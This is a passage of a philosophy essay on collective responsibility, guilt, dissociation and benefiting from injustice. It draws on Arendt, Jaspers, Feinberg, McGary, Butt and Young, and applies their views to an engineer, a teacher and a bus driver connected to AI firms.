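That tie makes citizens responsible for less than it may seem. They answer politically for how their state uses the technology and for what it does, or fails to do, about a company that sells a harmful chatbot. The company does not sell it in their name. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to check benefit claims, and the system wrongly cuts off 2,000 families. Part of the compensation will come from the bus driver's taxes. The driver did nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty, but it would be odd to tell the families that the matter has nothing to do with the driver. If the firm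 is based abroad and the driver's own government neither regulates it nor buys from it, the driver's responsibility extends only to what that government could have done to protect its residents.

Arendt denies that a clear conscience answers the charge of neglecting one's community. Someone who says "I could not have lived with myself" explains why they are not guilty, but not what they did for the people they live among. She observes that active resistance to bad governments has come more often from people who once took part in them than from innocent outsiders, and cites the German plotters against Hitler and the rebels in communist Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

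This sounds harsher than the 1964 essay, but Arendt still accepts powerlessness as an excuse for doing nothing. She doesn't accept it as an excuse from sharing in the consequences. A German who spent the war in a remote cottage may have had no means of resisting and no reason to feel guilty, but survivors could still fairly expect reparations after the war from the country that person belonged to.

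### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The philosopher Karl Jaspers, Arendt's former teacher, spent much of the Nazi period in something close to inner emigration. The Nazis forced him out of his professorship at Heidelberg in 1937, partly because his wife was Jewish, and the couple lived in seclusion until the war ended. He then gave a course of lectures on whether the Germans were guilty. The resulting book, *The Question of German Guilt* (1947, reissued 2000), distinguishes four kinds of guilt.

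| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who may judge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court | Punishment |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victors, after a war | Reparations and loss of political power |
| Moral | One's own acts and failures to act | One's own conscience, with help from close friends | Penance and renewal |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do all one could for the victims of a crime | God alone | A humbler view of oneself |

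Inner withdrawal prevents a person from incurring criminal guilt for as long as it lasts. It does not remove guilt for earlier crimes, so a judge who retired in 1936 would still have had to answer for an unlawful sentence passed in 1935.

Jaspers holds that people who withdraw from politics still bear full political guilt. He applies this even to monks, hermits, scholars and artists who have nothing to do with politics, because they too live under the protection and order of the state. Not voting doesn't remove the guilt, and neither does having warned of the disaster if the warning had no effect. He adds that people who keep out of politics give up the right to judge particular political decisions, since otherwise they would be taking part without risk.

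"Guilt" is a misleading word for this kind of responsibility, as Jaspers partly recognises. He often calls it liability and says that it leaves the soul untouched. Schaap (2001), in *Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility*, finds that Jaspers and Arendt both understand collective responsibility as a liability with a political basis.

A person who withdraws avoids only part of moral guilt, the part that comes from going along with the crowd and from the self-deception Jaspers found among people who stayed. He describes an army officer who planned to get rid of the Nazis after winning the war for them, and a professor who thought that frank discussion inside the Party was opposition. The professor's friend replied, "Your fight is a mirage", because the Party's leaders allowed such talk as long as everyone obeyed.

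But Jaspers also recognises a guilt of passivity. He agrees with Arendt that powerlessness excuses, and writes that "no moral law demands a spectacular death". But he thinks even powerless people could usually do something to protect someone in danger or relieve some suffering, and that those who were too frightened to do so are morally guilty. He also counts indifference, such as that of the many people who carried on with their parties and amusements when synagogues burned across Germany in November 1938. On his account, someone who withdrew into private life and refused to serve the regime could still be guilty of failing to help the family next door.

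Withdrawing from public life does not remove metaphysical guilt either. A person incurs this guilt by being present at a crime, or knowing of it, and failing to do everything possible to prevent it, even at the risk of their life. Jaspers writes "We are guilty of being alive" about himself and others who did not go out into the streets when the Nazis took their Jewish friends away. They stayed alive because they believed, correctly, that their deaths would have saved nobody. He considers this metaphysical guilt rather than a moral failing, because morality does not require a useless death.

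Arendt's principles leave little room for this fourth kind of guilt. In the 1964 essay, she says that feeling guilty without having done anything specific is just as mistaken as feeling innocent after doing wrong. She had seen innocent Germans declare their guilt while the criminals showed no remorse, and she thought the declarations helped the criminals. Jaspers partly guards against this, because he holds that nobody can accuse another person of metaphysical guilt. A survivor's shame can be a fitting response to a friend's death without giving others a reason to blame the survivor, but it would be clearer not to call that shame guilt.

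Metaphysical guilt has little relevance to the bus driver's relation to AI firms, since Jaspers has in mind crimes such as murder that happen in a person's presence or with their knowledge. His concept of guilt through passivity is more relevant, and would apply if the driver stayed at home during the colleague's dismissal hearing.

### Lawful companies in a democracy

Arendt warns that most of what she says about personal responsibility "applies to totalitarianism". She notes that even ordinary dictatorships usually leave private life and non-political work alone, and that their crimes are exceptions to the normal order. An AI company that obeys the law in a democracy is much further from her subject than those dictatorships are.

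Part of Arendt's argument still applies to people who work for institutions in free countries, beginning with her reply to those who said they were only cogs. She thinks any organisation depends on the support of the people who work in it. If an engineer says that the managers made the decisions, it is fair to ask why the engineer kept working for them. The wrong is normally far smaller than those tried in the post-war courts, but the engineer also has fewer mitigating circumstances, because a skilled employee in a free country can usually leave without risking anything worse than a pay cut.

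Large companies also share some of the features that made it easy for officials not to think about their work. In *Political Responsibility in the Construction of the Public Realm*, Sánchez Muñoz (2009) draws on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman to explain how a long chain of tasks can hide the final result from everyone who contributes to it and distance them from the people it harms. An engineer who improves one measure of how long users stay in conversation may never meet a user. Sánchez Muñoz also applies Arendt's ideas to democracies, arguing that citizens who retreat into private life out of disgust with politics leave the public sphere open to people who would destroy it.

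The lesser-evil argument can work by small steps in a company too. Suppose a team agrees to cut a model's safety testing from eight weeks to six, because otherwise the managers would give the work to a less careful team. The next year it accepts four weeks for the same reason, and then two. Members who would have resigned if someone had proposed two weeks at the start may now find it normal. They could guard against this by writing down in advance the shortest testing period they would accept.

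However, reasonable people inside and outside the company can disagree about whether two weeks of testing is enough, which was not true of the murder of innocent people. A rule against ever choosing the lesser evil would also make it impossible to run a hospital, whose managers must often decide which patients will wait. Compromise is an ordinary part of public life in a democracy, and the argument for staying to prevent something worse should be considered on the facts of each case. AI researchers now have their own version of this argument, which is that staying gives them a say in decisions.

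Arendt's reason for thinking that everyone in public life was implicated doesn't apply to AI firms either. No AI firm demands that teachers, actors and sports journalists accept its principles as a condition of working. A teacher can run a school choir, vote and sit on the town council without supporting the firm. Someone who wants no part in what the firm does therefore doesn't need to withdraw completely from public life.

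Withdrawing from public life is harder to defend in a democracy. Arendt excused inner emigrants under a dictatorship because they could do nothing else, but citizens of a democracy can vote, join a union, sue, write to a newspaper and find out who agrees with them. Each of these may achieve little for one person, but a person who can look for allies is not isolated, and so is not powerless in Arendt's sense. People in a democracy can therefore seldom use this excuse.

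People in free countries have a right that the Nazis' subjects lacked. Arendt counts freedom from politics among the liberties of these countries, and says that people usually forget to list it because they take it for granted. A bus driver may spend every evening fishing, and nobody may force the driver to attend a meeting. But this right doesn't protect the driver from a neighbour's complaint that others are doing all the work.

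Refusal can also be a way of taking part in public life. Arendt's example is the Americans who refused to be drafted for the Vietnam War. They often gave moral reasons, but she regards their refusal as essentially political because they were free to organise and could hope to change the policy. It was mainly about what the country was doing to others, whatever each refuser felt about their own conscience. In a passage quoted in *Eichmann in Jerusalem & Responsibility and Judgement*, she says that when everyone else is swept along, a refusal to join is conspicuous and so "becomes a kind of action". A teacher who openly declines to use a chatbot that all the other staff use is acting in this sense, while one who quietly avoids it at home is not.

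Political responsibility carries over most fully, since neither Arendt nor Jaspers limits it to dictatorships. *Jaspers on collective responsibility and polarization*, a blog post, reads Jaspers's political guilt as belonging to every member of a political community, "a democracy or otherwise". If anything, the claim is easier to accept in a democracy, where citizens choose the government that acts in their name. The claim is weakest for residents who have no say in that choice. A bus driver who immigrated last year pays the same taxes as the other drivers but may not be able to vote. That driver is hardly as responsible for the country's AI laws as they are, but can still join the union.

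## What it takes to dissociate oneself from a group

Firms, professions, churches and clubs are usually easier to leave than a state, and in most of them some members object to what the others do. Dissociation is what a member must do to stop sharing responsibility for a group's conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether it takes a resignation, a public protest or much more, and one doubts that members of some groups can do it at all.

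Dissociating oneself doesn't undo earlier contributions to the group's work, but it is less clear what members owe if they did little except belong.

### Liability for what other members did

In 1968, Joel Feinberg asked when everyone in a group can be liable for what a few of them did. In his essay, republished in Russian as *Коллективная ответственность* (2025), he separates liability from guilt. If a company has vouched for someone who then steals from his employer and disappears, the company must repay the money, but it does not take on the thief's guilt.

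Feinberg thinks it is fair to make a whole group liable only if its members have solidarity, prior notice that they will be liable, and some opportunity to control the people they answer for. Solidarity means that they share interests, care about one another, and prosper or suffer together.

Villages in medieval England met these conditions. The authorities placed each man in a group of neighbours who vouched for his behaviour, and fined every member if the group failed to produce him to answer a criminal charge. The neighbours worked side by side in the fields, knew the rule and could restrain a troublemaker. Feinberg considers this reasonable for a time without professional police, but it would be unfair on a modern street, where people move often and hardly know what their neighbours do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives a modern example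 from the US Navy, which sometimes cancels shore leave for all of a ship's enlisted sailors because several of them misbehaved. The punishment usually hurts morale and fails to achieve its purpose.

Feinberg suggests that the best sign of solidarity with a group is pride or shame in what its other members do. An American appalled by US foreign policy may be ashamed of it, while a European with the same opinion is more likely to be angry. Feinberg felt no shame over the slave traders of the seventeenth century because he had no sense of belonging with white people in general.

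If solidarity helps make people liable, losing it might release them. Feinberg considers this possibility for white people in the segregated American South. He guesses that 99 percent of them approved of the system, and he would exempt the few who hated it and did not think of themselves as Southerners. But he treats respect and material comfort as evidence that a person was not one of those few. A prosperous white doctor whom other white people in town respected would presumably not have been exempt, even if the doctor privately deplored segregation.

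### McGary's conditions

McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, understands Feinberg to mean that someone like this doctor has a stain on his record but is not open to any penalty. McGary thinks some penalties are justified. Others withhold favours from people who break moral norms, and being open to such treatment is part of what he means by moral liability. He leaves open whether members should, all things considered, pay restitution to the victims, and argues only that they can't reject the victims' claim simply by denying that they are morally liable.

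McGary also thinks Feinberg requires too much for solidarity. A poor resident of Watts, in Los Angeles, may have little in common with a rich resident of Beverly Hills, but they can unite to stop another state from taking California's water. People also identify with a nation or a race for the security and benefits of belonging to it, often without being fully aware that they do.

McGary's theory is about practices, meaning accepted and often habitual ways of acting, rather than single acts. His example is blockbusting, in which an estate agent sells a black family a house in a white neighbourhood for less than its market price. The agent knows that white families will then move out and that he can sell their homes to other black families at a large profit.

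A person is liable for such a practice if two conditions hold. The first is that they know about the practice or should have known. McGary accepts ignorance as an excuse only from people who have made a reasonable effort to find out.

The second condition, as McGary printed it, consists of three alternatives with "or" between them:

- the person identifies or has solidarity with those who engage in the practice;
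- the person does not sufficiently dissociate from it;
- the person's failure to dissociate was not part of a reasonable strategy to prevent further or greater harm.

Taken literally, the second alternative would make an undercover agent liable, because someone who pretends to collaborate with a tyrant to bring him down has not dissociated himself. But McGary says we would not want to hold such a person liable, and calls his conduct commendable. The third alternative must therefore be an exception to the second. People who fail to dissociate themselves are liable unless they held back as part of a reasonable strategy against the harm.

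The other alternatives also need the limits McGary adds when he explains them. Enjoying the security of belonging to a powerful group makes someone liable only if the group is oppressive and such feelings contribute to the oppression. When he answers the objection that his theory demands too much, he speaks only of practices "caused by a group that he identifies with". Without that limit, the bus driver would be liable for every injustice reported on the evening news.

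McGary admits that he can't say precisely how much dissociation is sufficient, but he sets some standards. Publicly denouncing the practice is enough only for people who can do nothing more, and even they must refuse any gains from it. Usually a person must also take direct action, and some may have to leave the group altogether. He expects more from people with power and influence, and takes into account the risk a person would run, the time they have and the control they could exercise. When slavery was legal in the United States, its opponents had few legal means of fighting it, but they could still join the abolitionist movement. McGary thinks those who joined succeeded in dissociating themselves from slavery.

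He doesn't think this is too much to ask, since nobody has to travel far or spend more than a modest sum. But the exception for reasonable strategies is easy to abuse. McGary concedes that resistance can be hard to tell from collaboration, and many officials who stayed in their posts under Hitler would have claimed the exception. A fair test here, as in Anton Schmidt's case, is whom a person helped and what they risked.

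### Leaving without giving a reason

Suppose the engineer tells everyone at the AI firm that they are leaving for family reasons, and keeps shares that will gain value as the firm grows. This silent exit fails McGary's test because the engineer has not denounced what the firm does, acted against it or refused to profit from it. If a confidentiality agreement makes it risky to speak, McGary would ask less of the engineer, but would still expect some action. The engineer could give away the profit on the shares, or help a group that is pressing for better rules.

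The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff would deny that this failure makes the engineer responsible for what the firm does. In *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* (2014), he holds that all responsibility is individual, so people are not automatically responsible for what their group does, even if they never dissociate themselves from it. He is replying to David Miller, who believes that white Southerners shared responsibility for racist violence because they helped sustain the climate of opinion behind it. Miller includes those who spoke against the violence but kept taking part in the community.

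Steinhoff objects that taking part in a community includes going to the baker and talking to people, which black Southerners did too. He also imagines Bob, who joins civil rights protests knowing they may provoke the Ku Klux Klan. The Klan then murders another protester. Bob's protest contributed to the climate in which the murder took place, but Steinhoff thinks it would be absurd to make him pay compensation for it. Steinhoff thinks the movement should choose less provocative methods, though, if they would work equally well.

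Steinhoff is right that failing to condemn something is not the same as doing it. But McGary thinks silence can matter because a group's power depends partly on its members' support. On that reasoning, the engineer's liability for leaving quietly depends on whether the silence helped the firm. A head of safety's silence might reassure customers, but if the engineer was one of 3,000 employees and nobody outside noticed the resignation, the silence gave the firm almost no support.

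### Dissociation as an expressive act

The philosopher Christopher Bennett (2023) thinks dissociation can matter even when it has no effect on anyone's power. In *Desert and Dissociation*, he describes an employee, B, who takes a job as a close personal aide to a powerful man. B knows that the man preys sexually on people with less power and blames him for it. But B has few other options and wants to keep the job, so he laughs at the man's jokes and acts as if nothing were wrong. B feels compromised, and Bennett thinks he is right to, because he has become partly complicit.

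Bennett explains this through what he calls expressive actions, which mark the significance of a situation rather than change it. Christians kneel in church, for example, because making oneself low is a fitting way to express humility before God. Bennett argues that the fitting way to mark a serious wrong is to withdraw some of the usual signs of respect and goodwill from the wrongdoer for a time. Doing nothing wouldn't mark the wrong at all, and a reward would convey the opposite of what is needed. Permanently shutting the wrongdoer out would in most cases be excessive, because people who do wrong usually still respond to moral reasons in other parts of their lives. Someone who ought to withdraw these signs and doesn't remains associated with the wrong.

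On this account, B would be a better person if he had never taken the job, or if he left after openly expressing his blame. The engineer's warm farewell to the managers would not be enough either, because it expresses no blame. But an engineer who declined the party and stopped having dinner with the founders would have partly dissociated from them, even without publicity.

Bennett thinks people are unlikely to be complicit if they fail to blame a distant stranger with whom they have no relationship, though he leaves the exact limits of complicity for later work. In a footnote, he compares B to Pakistani players at Yorkshire County Cricket Club, who could either speak out about racism and risk their positions or accept a morally compromised position. It seems harsh to hold the players to the same standard as B, because they were the targets of the racism. McGary could avoid doing so by pointing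 to the risk they faced.

Bennett's argument also has a gap. He objects to a rival theory on the grounds that failing to respond properly to a wrong is a further wrong, which isn't the same as sharing responsibility for the first. A critic could make the same objection to Bennett's own theory. B doesn't take his employer's conduct as seriously as he should, but that alone doesn't seem to make him share responsibility for it. B's complicity is easier to explain by the help he gives his employer every day.

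### When opposing a practice means taking part in it

Most philosophers who accept collective responsibility agree that members who openly resist their group's wrongdoing do not share responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Feinberg and McGary among these philosophers. Juha Räikkä rejected this view in a 1997 paper.

His main example, which an unpublished reply called *Rogue Opposition* describes, is an imaginary people who sacrifice human beings because most of them wrongly believe that their health depends on it. There are good libraries nearby, so they could easily learn the truth. Räikkä lists four questions that people ask when deciding whether every member is responsible:

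1. Can everyone oppose the practice without serious risk of being killed or tortured?
2. Can everyone oppose it by appealing to values that the group shares and facts that are readily available?
3. Is everyone free of any reason to think that opposing it would be completely futile?
4. Does everyone accept the practice without opposing it?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, people conclude that every member is at least partly responsible. If any answer is no, they conclude that some members are not responsible.

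Räikkä thinks only genuine opposition counts, even though the fourth question seems to excuse dissenters. Opposition doesn't count if it comes far too late, is clearly ineffective or does more harm than it prevents. He therefore rejects the view that a purely symbolic protest can clear a person of responsibility. He and Bennett disagree less than it may seem, because a gesture can show that someone doesn't accept a practice even if it doesn't make up for what they contribute to it.

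Räikkä also argues that a dissenter may have to take part in a practice to oppose it effectively. If the group listens only to people who attend the sacrifices, a dissenter must either support the practice by attending or have no influence. He thinks people in rich countries face a similar problem when they object to pollution or to the overuse of poor countries' resources. If they give up the usual way of life, others won't take them seriously, but if they keep it, they support what they oppose. He concludes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone may have acted as they ought, all things considered, "but still share responsibility for the group's evil practices".

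It is hard to see how a person can be to blame for doing what they ought to have done. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Räikkä has to give up the usual requirement that people have control over what we blame them for. His argument is more convincing about liability than about blame. A campaigner who flies to a climate conference may be right to go, but the flight still pollutes, and it would be fair to expect the campaigner to pay towards reducing that pollution.

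How often this problem arises in the AI industry depends on what critics must do to be heard. The teacher can explain what is wrong with automated marking without using a chatbot. An engineer who stays at a firm because its managers listen only to staff is much closer to Räikkä's dissenter, since the engineer has to keep building the models to argue about how they should be built.

### Members who lose the vote

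In *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, David Miller imagines a factory that its workers run themselves. The factory pollutes, and a minority of the workers want to switch to a cleaner process that costs more. They lose the vote, and the factory later has to pay for the damage. Miller argues that the minority must bear their share of the cost because they received an income and other benefits from the factory and had a fair chance to persuade the others.

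Suppose 100 workers vote 60 to 40 to keep the old process, and the damage costs $300,000. If everyone pays equally, each worker owes $3,000. If the 40 who voted against are exempt, the other 60 owe $5,000 each. An exemption would also give workers a reason to vote against any risky plan they expected to pass without their votes, because they would share the profits if it went well and avoid the bill if it went badly.

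Asking the 40 to pay does not require blaming them. They may have done everything McGary could ask of people in their position and still owe $3,000, because Miller's argument is about dividing costs fairly. A worker who resigned after the vote would have a good case for paying nothing towards later pollution, but not for refusing to share the cost of pollution from earlier years.

Miller thinks nations can be collectively responsible in a similar way to employee-led businesses. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that this analogy fails in several ways. For example, changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries, and some citizens have never had a fair chance to influence what their country does.

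The political theorist Avia Pasternak defends citizens' liability differently in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021). Pasternak starts from the idea that people act together when each intends to do their part towards a shared goal, which is close to Kutz's account of complicity. Members who disagree with a decision often keep playing their role in the group, and Pasternak says this makes them part of the "we" that carried it out. Citizens of a democracy play their part by paying taxes, obeying the law and taking part in elections, though hardly any of them make a decisive difference. They therefore share responsibility for repairing their state's wrongs, even though many of them are not to blame.

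On this view, a citizen can't end that responsibility by protesting, or by giving up on politics while still paying taxes and obeying the law. Pasternak makes an exception for people who see their membership as alien to them or forced on them. Not having chosen it isn't enough, since few people choose their family or religion, yet most value these ties and accept the obligations that come with them. Surveys show that most citizens of democracies likewise consider citizenship an important part of who they are. By contrast, many Iraqis served in the army, attended rallies or informed on dissidents when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but repression and indoctrination were so severe that most had no chance to reflect on their citizenship. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Pasternak concludes that most citizens of non-democratic states should not pay for what their states do.

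The exception gives a lot of weight to how people feel about their state. A rich man who despises his country but lives comfortably under its protection might escape liability, while a poor patriot whom the state has always neglected would have to pay. It would be fairer to consider how the state has treated people as well as how they regard it. Otherwise, anyone could avoid paying by announcing that they had never accepted their citizenship.

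### A firm, a profession and a state

The philosopher Jan Narveson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, classifies groups by whether people can freely enter and leave them. He thinks that the less freedom members have, the less responsible they are for what the group does. Of the three test cases, only the engineer has belonged to an AI firm, and was free both to join and to leave. The teacher and the bus driver have no membership to give up, so nobody can reasonably require them to denounce the firm to show that they had no part in it.

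Miller's argument about the factory applies only weakly to the engineer, because AI firms don't normally let their staff vote on what to release. Under McGary's test, which is more relevant, an engineer with little influence might dissociate themselves by publishing their reasons for resigning, supporting a campaign for better rules and giving up any further gains from their shares, whether or not benefiting from a wrong is enough to make a person liable. A former head of research would have to do more, such as giving evidence to a regulator.

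An engineer who resigns from one firm still belongs to the profession. Suppose AI engineers commonly release models before anyone outside their firms has tested them. The engineer knows this, but still goes to the same conferences and feels proud when a former colleague wins a prize. Feinberg would regard that pride as a sign of solidarity. McGary would then expect the engineer to dissociate from the practice, even if the engineer's new employer tests its models properly. The engineer could do this by speaking against the practice at the next conference.

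In the teacher's own profession, it might become normal to let chatbots mark essays that no teacher has read. If a teacher knows about this and identifies with other teachers, quietly marking their own pupils' essays is not enough. They could object at a staff meeting or ask their union to oppose the practice. Bus drivers don't run the camera system that monitors them, so they have no comparable practice to disown.

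All three also belong to a state. If the welfare office in the last section kept using the AI system that wrongly cut off families' benefits, McGary would ask citizens who knew about it to act in proportion to their influence, such as by joining a campaign. The driver would have an excuse if the errors had received little publicity. On Pasternak's account, citizens who campaigned against the system would still share the cost of compensation.

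Citizens could separate themselves further from the state by refusing to pay tax. During the Vietnam War, Feinberg wondered whether paying war taxes gave him a share of the blame. He thought that going to prison just to avoid an indirect connection with an evil would be heroic, which is more than a citizen can ordinarily owe.

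## Benefiting from an unjust structure and living inside it

The bus driver has never belonged to an AI firm and has contributed almost nothing to any of them. But the driver pays into a pension fund that may hold shares in one. If it does, and the firm makes some of its profit by treating people unjustly, part of that profit will reach the driver, who never asked for it and may never hear of it. The teacher may gain in the same way without ever using a chatbot.

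Some philosophers think that people who keep benefits from an injustice can have a duty to those who suffered it. Young bases responsibility on the ordinary things people do within an unjust social structure, whether or not they benefit from doing them.

### Keeping the proceeds

The political theorist Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), imagines four people, A, B, C and D, who each farm a quarter of a remote island. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos of an edible root a year. The others work five hours a day and harvest 200 kilos each, the minimum a person needs to survive. One year D secretly tries to divert an underground river to her own land, but gets the engineering wrong. B's harvest doubles to 400 kilos, C and D harvest nothing, and D kills herself in despair. C will die unless A or B gives up some of their crop.

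David Miller, who devised the factory example in the last section, holds that people may have a duty to help because they caused the trouble, are to blame for it, are able to help, or belong to the same community as the victim. On the island, A and B differ on only one of these grounds, the ability to help, and A has more to spare. Butt thinks it would still be wrong to assign the duty to A, because B's extra 200 kilos came from the act that ruined C. He therefore adds benefiting from the injustice to Miller's list.

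Robert Fullinwider argues that people owe nothing for benefits they did not choose. In his example, a man pays builders to repair his driveway, but an enemy switches the instructions and the builders pave his neighbour's driveway instead. Fullinwider thinks it would be generous of the neighbour to pay, but not his duty. Butt replies that the neighbour can pay part of the cost, rather than all or none of it. If the work cost £500 and the neighbour would gladly have paid £200 for it, he can give the man £200 and be no worse off than if the enemy had not interfered.

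On this view, a beneficiary owes at most the victim's uncompensated loss or the beneficiary's net gain, whichever is smaller. Butt generally expects the wrongdoer to compensate the victim first, so the beneficiary's duty usually matters only when the wrongdoer can't or won't.

Butt's main argument is that consistency requires people who condemn an injustice to undo its effects where they can do so without becoming victims themselves. Suppose a woman inherits a house because someone else tampered with a will. If she says she is sorry about it but keeps the house, her regret is hard to take seriously. Butt also thinks an innocent beneficiary can become a wrongdoer. The neighbour has done nothing wrong when he comes home to a new driveway, but he becomes a wrongdoer if he learns how he got it, sees that nobody else will compensate the man next door, and does nothing.

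*Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (Barry and Wiens, 2014) argues that benefiting from wrongdoing does not by itself create a duty. In one of its cases, a man escapes a terrorist's bomb by going into a café, where he meets a woman who becomes his partner in a very profitable business. Both owe their fortune to the bombing, but it is hard to believe that this gives them a special duty to the injured.

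They propose that a beneficiary has such a duty only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. This can happen when someone keeps something the victim has a claim to, or its value, as when a thief gives a stolen car to a friend who doesn't know it was stolen. It can also happen when someone benefits from a practice that violates other people's claims. If a law firm's promotion system works against women, a man it promotes has a duty to the women even though no particular woman had a claim to his job. His duty ends once the firm fully compensates the women and reforms the system, even though he keeps the better job.

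Butt could agree about the café, because he counts only what he calls the "automatic effects" of an injustice, and the partners presumably earned most of their money by working. He disagrees more clearly with Barry and Wiens about intended benefits. In 1993, a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles to help her rival Steffi Graf return to the top of the rankings. Butt thinks the people whom a wrongdoer meant to benefit should feel the duty to put things right most strongly, since otherwise the wrongdoer has succeeded. Barry and Wiens find it implausible that Graf owed Seles more than the other players who gained from her absence did. They seem right, because Graf had no control over a stranger's motives.

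### Gains one cannot refuse

Suppose an AI firm illegally underpays the people who label its training data. The driver's pension fund has made the driver $1,000 on the firm's shares, $50 of it because of the underpayment. On Butt's theory, if the firm refuses to pay the workers what it owes them, the driver may owe them up to $50.

The driver can't withdraw the $50 before retirement and has no way of calculating it. Butt admits that it is often hard to compare the actual world with one without the injustice, and he doubts that courts could enforce many of these duties. He would rather have people ask themselves honestly where their advantages come from. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who inherits a plantation, but much less reasonable to ask it of a bus driver whose fund holds shares in 3,000 companies.

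Barry and Wiens allow a beneficiary to work for reform instead of paying compensation, which gives the driver a more practical way to meet the duty. If other members of the fund are petitioning its managers to vote for back pay, the driver could sign the petition.

Selling the shares would not end a duty based on benefit, because the seller keeps the gain as cash. Barry and Wiens similarly argue that if the friend sells the stolen car, the owner's claim passes to the money. The engineer who resigned and then sold a large block of shares at a profit therefore still benefits, and has less excuse than the driver for not knowing where the money came from.

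Barry and Wiens think that people who buy cheap clothes from sweatshops owe something to the workers, even if they could not have known about the conditions and did nothing wrong by buying. By the same reasoning, the driver would owe the underpaid workers something if the insurance cost $15 less because the insurer used their model. But the friend with the stolen car can end the owner's loss by returning it, while paying the insurer an extra $15 would do nothing for the workers. In the driver's case, the failure to compensate them or press for reform sustains the harm, and people who gained nothing fail to do that too. Benefit seems to be a reason for asking the driver to act before others, which is closer to Butt's view than Barry and Wiens intend.

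People can gain at someone else's expense without gaining from injustice. Suppose the insurer lawfully replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot and cuts its prices. Whether customers owe the former staff anything depends on whether the insurer, or the state that regulates it, violated a claim the staff had. Barry and Wiens expect disagreement about such cases to continue until people agree about the underlying claims.

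### Sandy and the housing market

Nobody is obviously to blame in the main example of Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). In Smyth's retelling in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* (2021), Sandy is a single mother who has to leave her flat and find another in a large city. She has spent her savings on things she needs to keep her job and raise her children, and can't afford the advance payment landlords demand. She may soon be homeless. She has not been reckless, no landlord has cheated her, and no discriminatory law stands in her way. Landlords charge what the market allows, other tenants look for the best flats they can afford, and homeowners try to protect their property values. A review of the book describes the example as a series of individually inoffensive decisions that leave some people with nowhere suitable to live.

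Young calls this structural injustice because the combined actions of institutions and individuals put a large group of people under a systematic threat of deprivation or domination, while giving others power or plentiful opportunities. Anyone on a low income whose landlord wants the flat back has the same bad luck as Sandy.

Under Young's social connection model, people are responsible for a structural injustice if their actions contribute to the processes that produce it, even when nobody can trace a particular part of the outcome to a particular person. She contrasts this with the liability model in five ways.

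| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, which implies that others are not | Everyone who takes part, even if some are also guilty of crimes |
| Normal conditions | Acceptable, so a wrong is a departure from them | Possibly unjust themselves |
| Time | Mainly the past | Mainly the future |
| How people hold it | Separately, each for their own act | Together, each for an inseparable part |
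| How they meet it | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | By acting with others to change the structure |

If a landlord broke the law by turning Sandy away because she had children, a court could fine him. The liability model suits that case, and Young does not want to abolish it. But Sandy would still need a flat, and the next family would face the same rents. Young similarly says that for every sweatshop that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

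### Why leaving is not enough

A homeowner who dislikes this housing market could move away, but would probably sell at the market price. A homeowner who let a basement flat to Sandy for half the usual rent would help her greatly, but change nothing for anyone else. Young makes much the same point about a shopper who refuses to buy anything from sweatshops. The refusal may be admirable, but it does not fulfil the shopper's share of the duty to change the clothing trade.

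Young bases responsibility on contributing to a structure, so a person who completely stopped contributing would seem to have no further responsibility on that ground. But it is hard to imagine how anyone could do this with housing, since everyone has to live somewhere. The AI industry is easier to avoid, but the teacher who refuses to use chatbots still competes for jobs, puts money in a bank and works in a school that buys software. The bus driver does most of these things too. Young's argument is strongest when people cannot live an ordinary life without contributing, and weaker when a person's only tie to the industry is remote.

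Young lists four excuses people use to avoid this kind of responsibility. They say that social forces leave them no choice, that they have no connection with the harm, that they already have duties to people closer to them, or that changing things is somebody else's job. Someone who has opted out will find it especially tempting to deny any connection. Each excuse may contain some truth, and Young accepts that nobody can work against every injustice they are connected to.

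To help people decide what to do, Young sets out considerations for reasoning about their own part. In the book there are four:

- **Power**: how far a person can influence the process. An AI firm's managers have far more power than its users, and the former engineer has some, because regulators and journalists may listen to someone who knows how the firm works.
- **Privilege**: how much a person gains from the structure. People who gain a lot can usually change their habits or give time and money without hardship, as the engineer could after several years on a high salary.
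- **Interest**: how much a person stands to gain from change. Sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in reforming sweatshops, so Young thinks they share responsibility too. She cites research suggesting that monitoring schemes which leave workers out often fail.
- **Collective ability**: whether a person belongs to an organisation that could act, such as a union or a church. The teacher and the driver could both work through their unions.

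These considerations can conflict. The driver has little power or privilege, but has a strong interest in how employers use AI because cameras monitor drivers at work.

### Responsibility without guilt

Young refuses to call any of this guilt because the people involved usually follow accepted rules, intend no harm and cannot know what their own actions contribute. She also thinks blame is impractical, since people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and look for someone else to blame, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. She would rather ask them to help than have them argue about how much was their fault.

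Martha Nussbaum objects to this in her foreword to the book. If someone has a duty to act against an injustice and doesn't act in time, then "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". It would hardly be a duty if people could ignore it indefinitely without blame.

Smyth defends Young's consistency. He compares her concept of responsibility with the word "tomorrow", which refers to a different day depending on when someone says it. Responsibility for structural injustice might likewise always concern what people should do from now on, and never what they failed to do before. This avoids a contradiction, but Smyth does not think human beings could live by it. If someone explains to kind homeowners how they contribute to Sandy's troubles, the homeowners will feel ashamed, however often they hear that nobody is blaming them. Young also says that people "can and should be criticized"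 for taking no action, and Smyth sees no practical difference between such criticism and blame.

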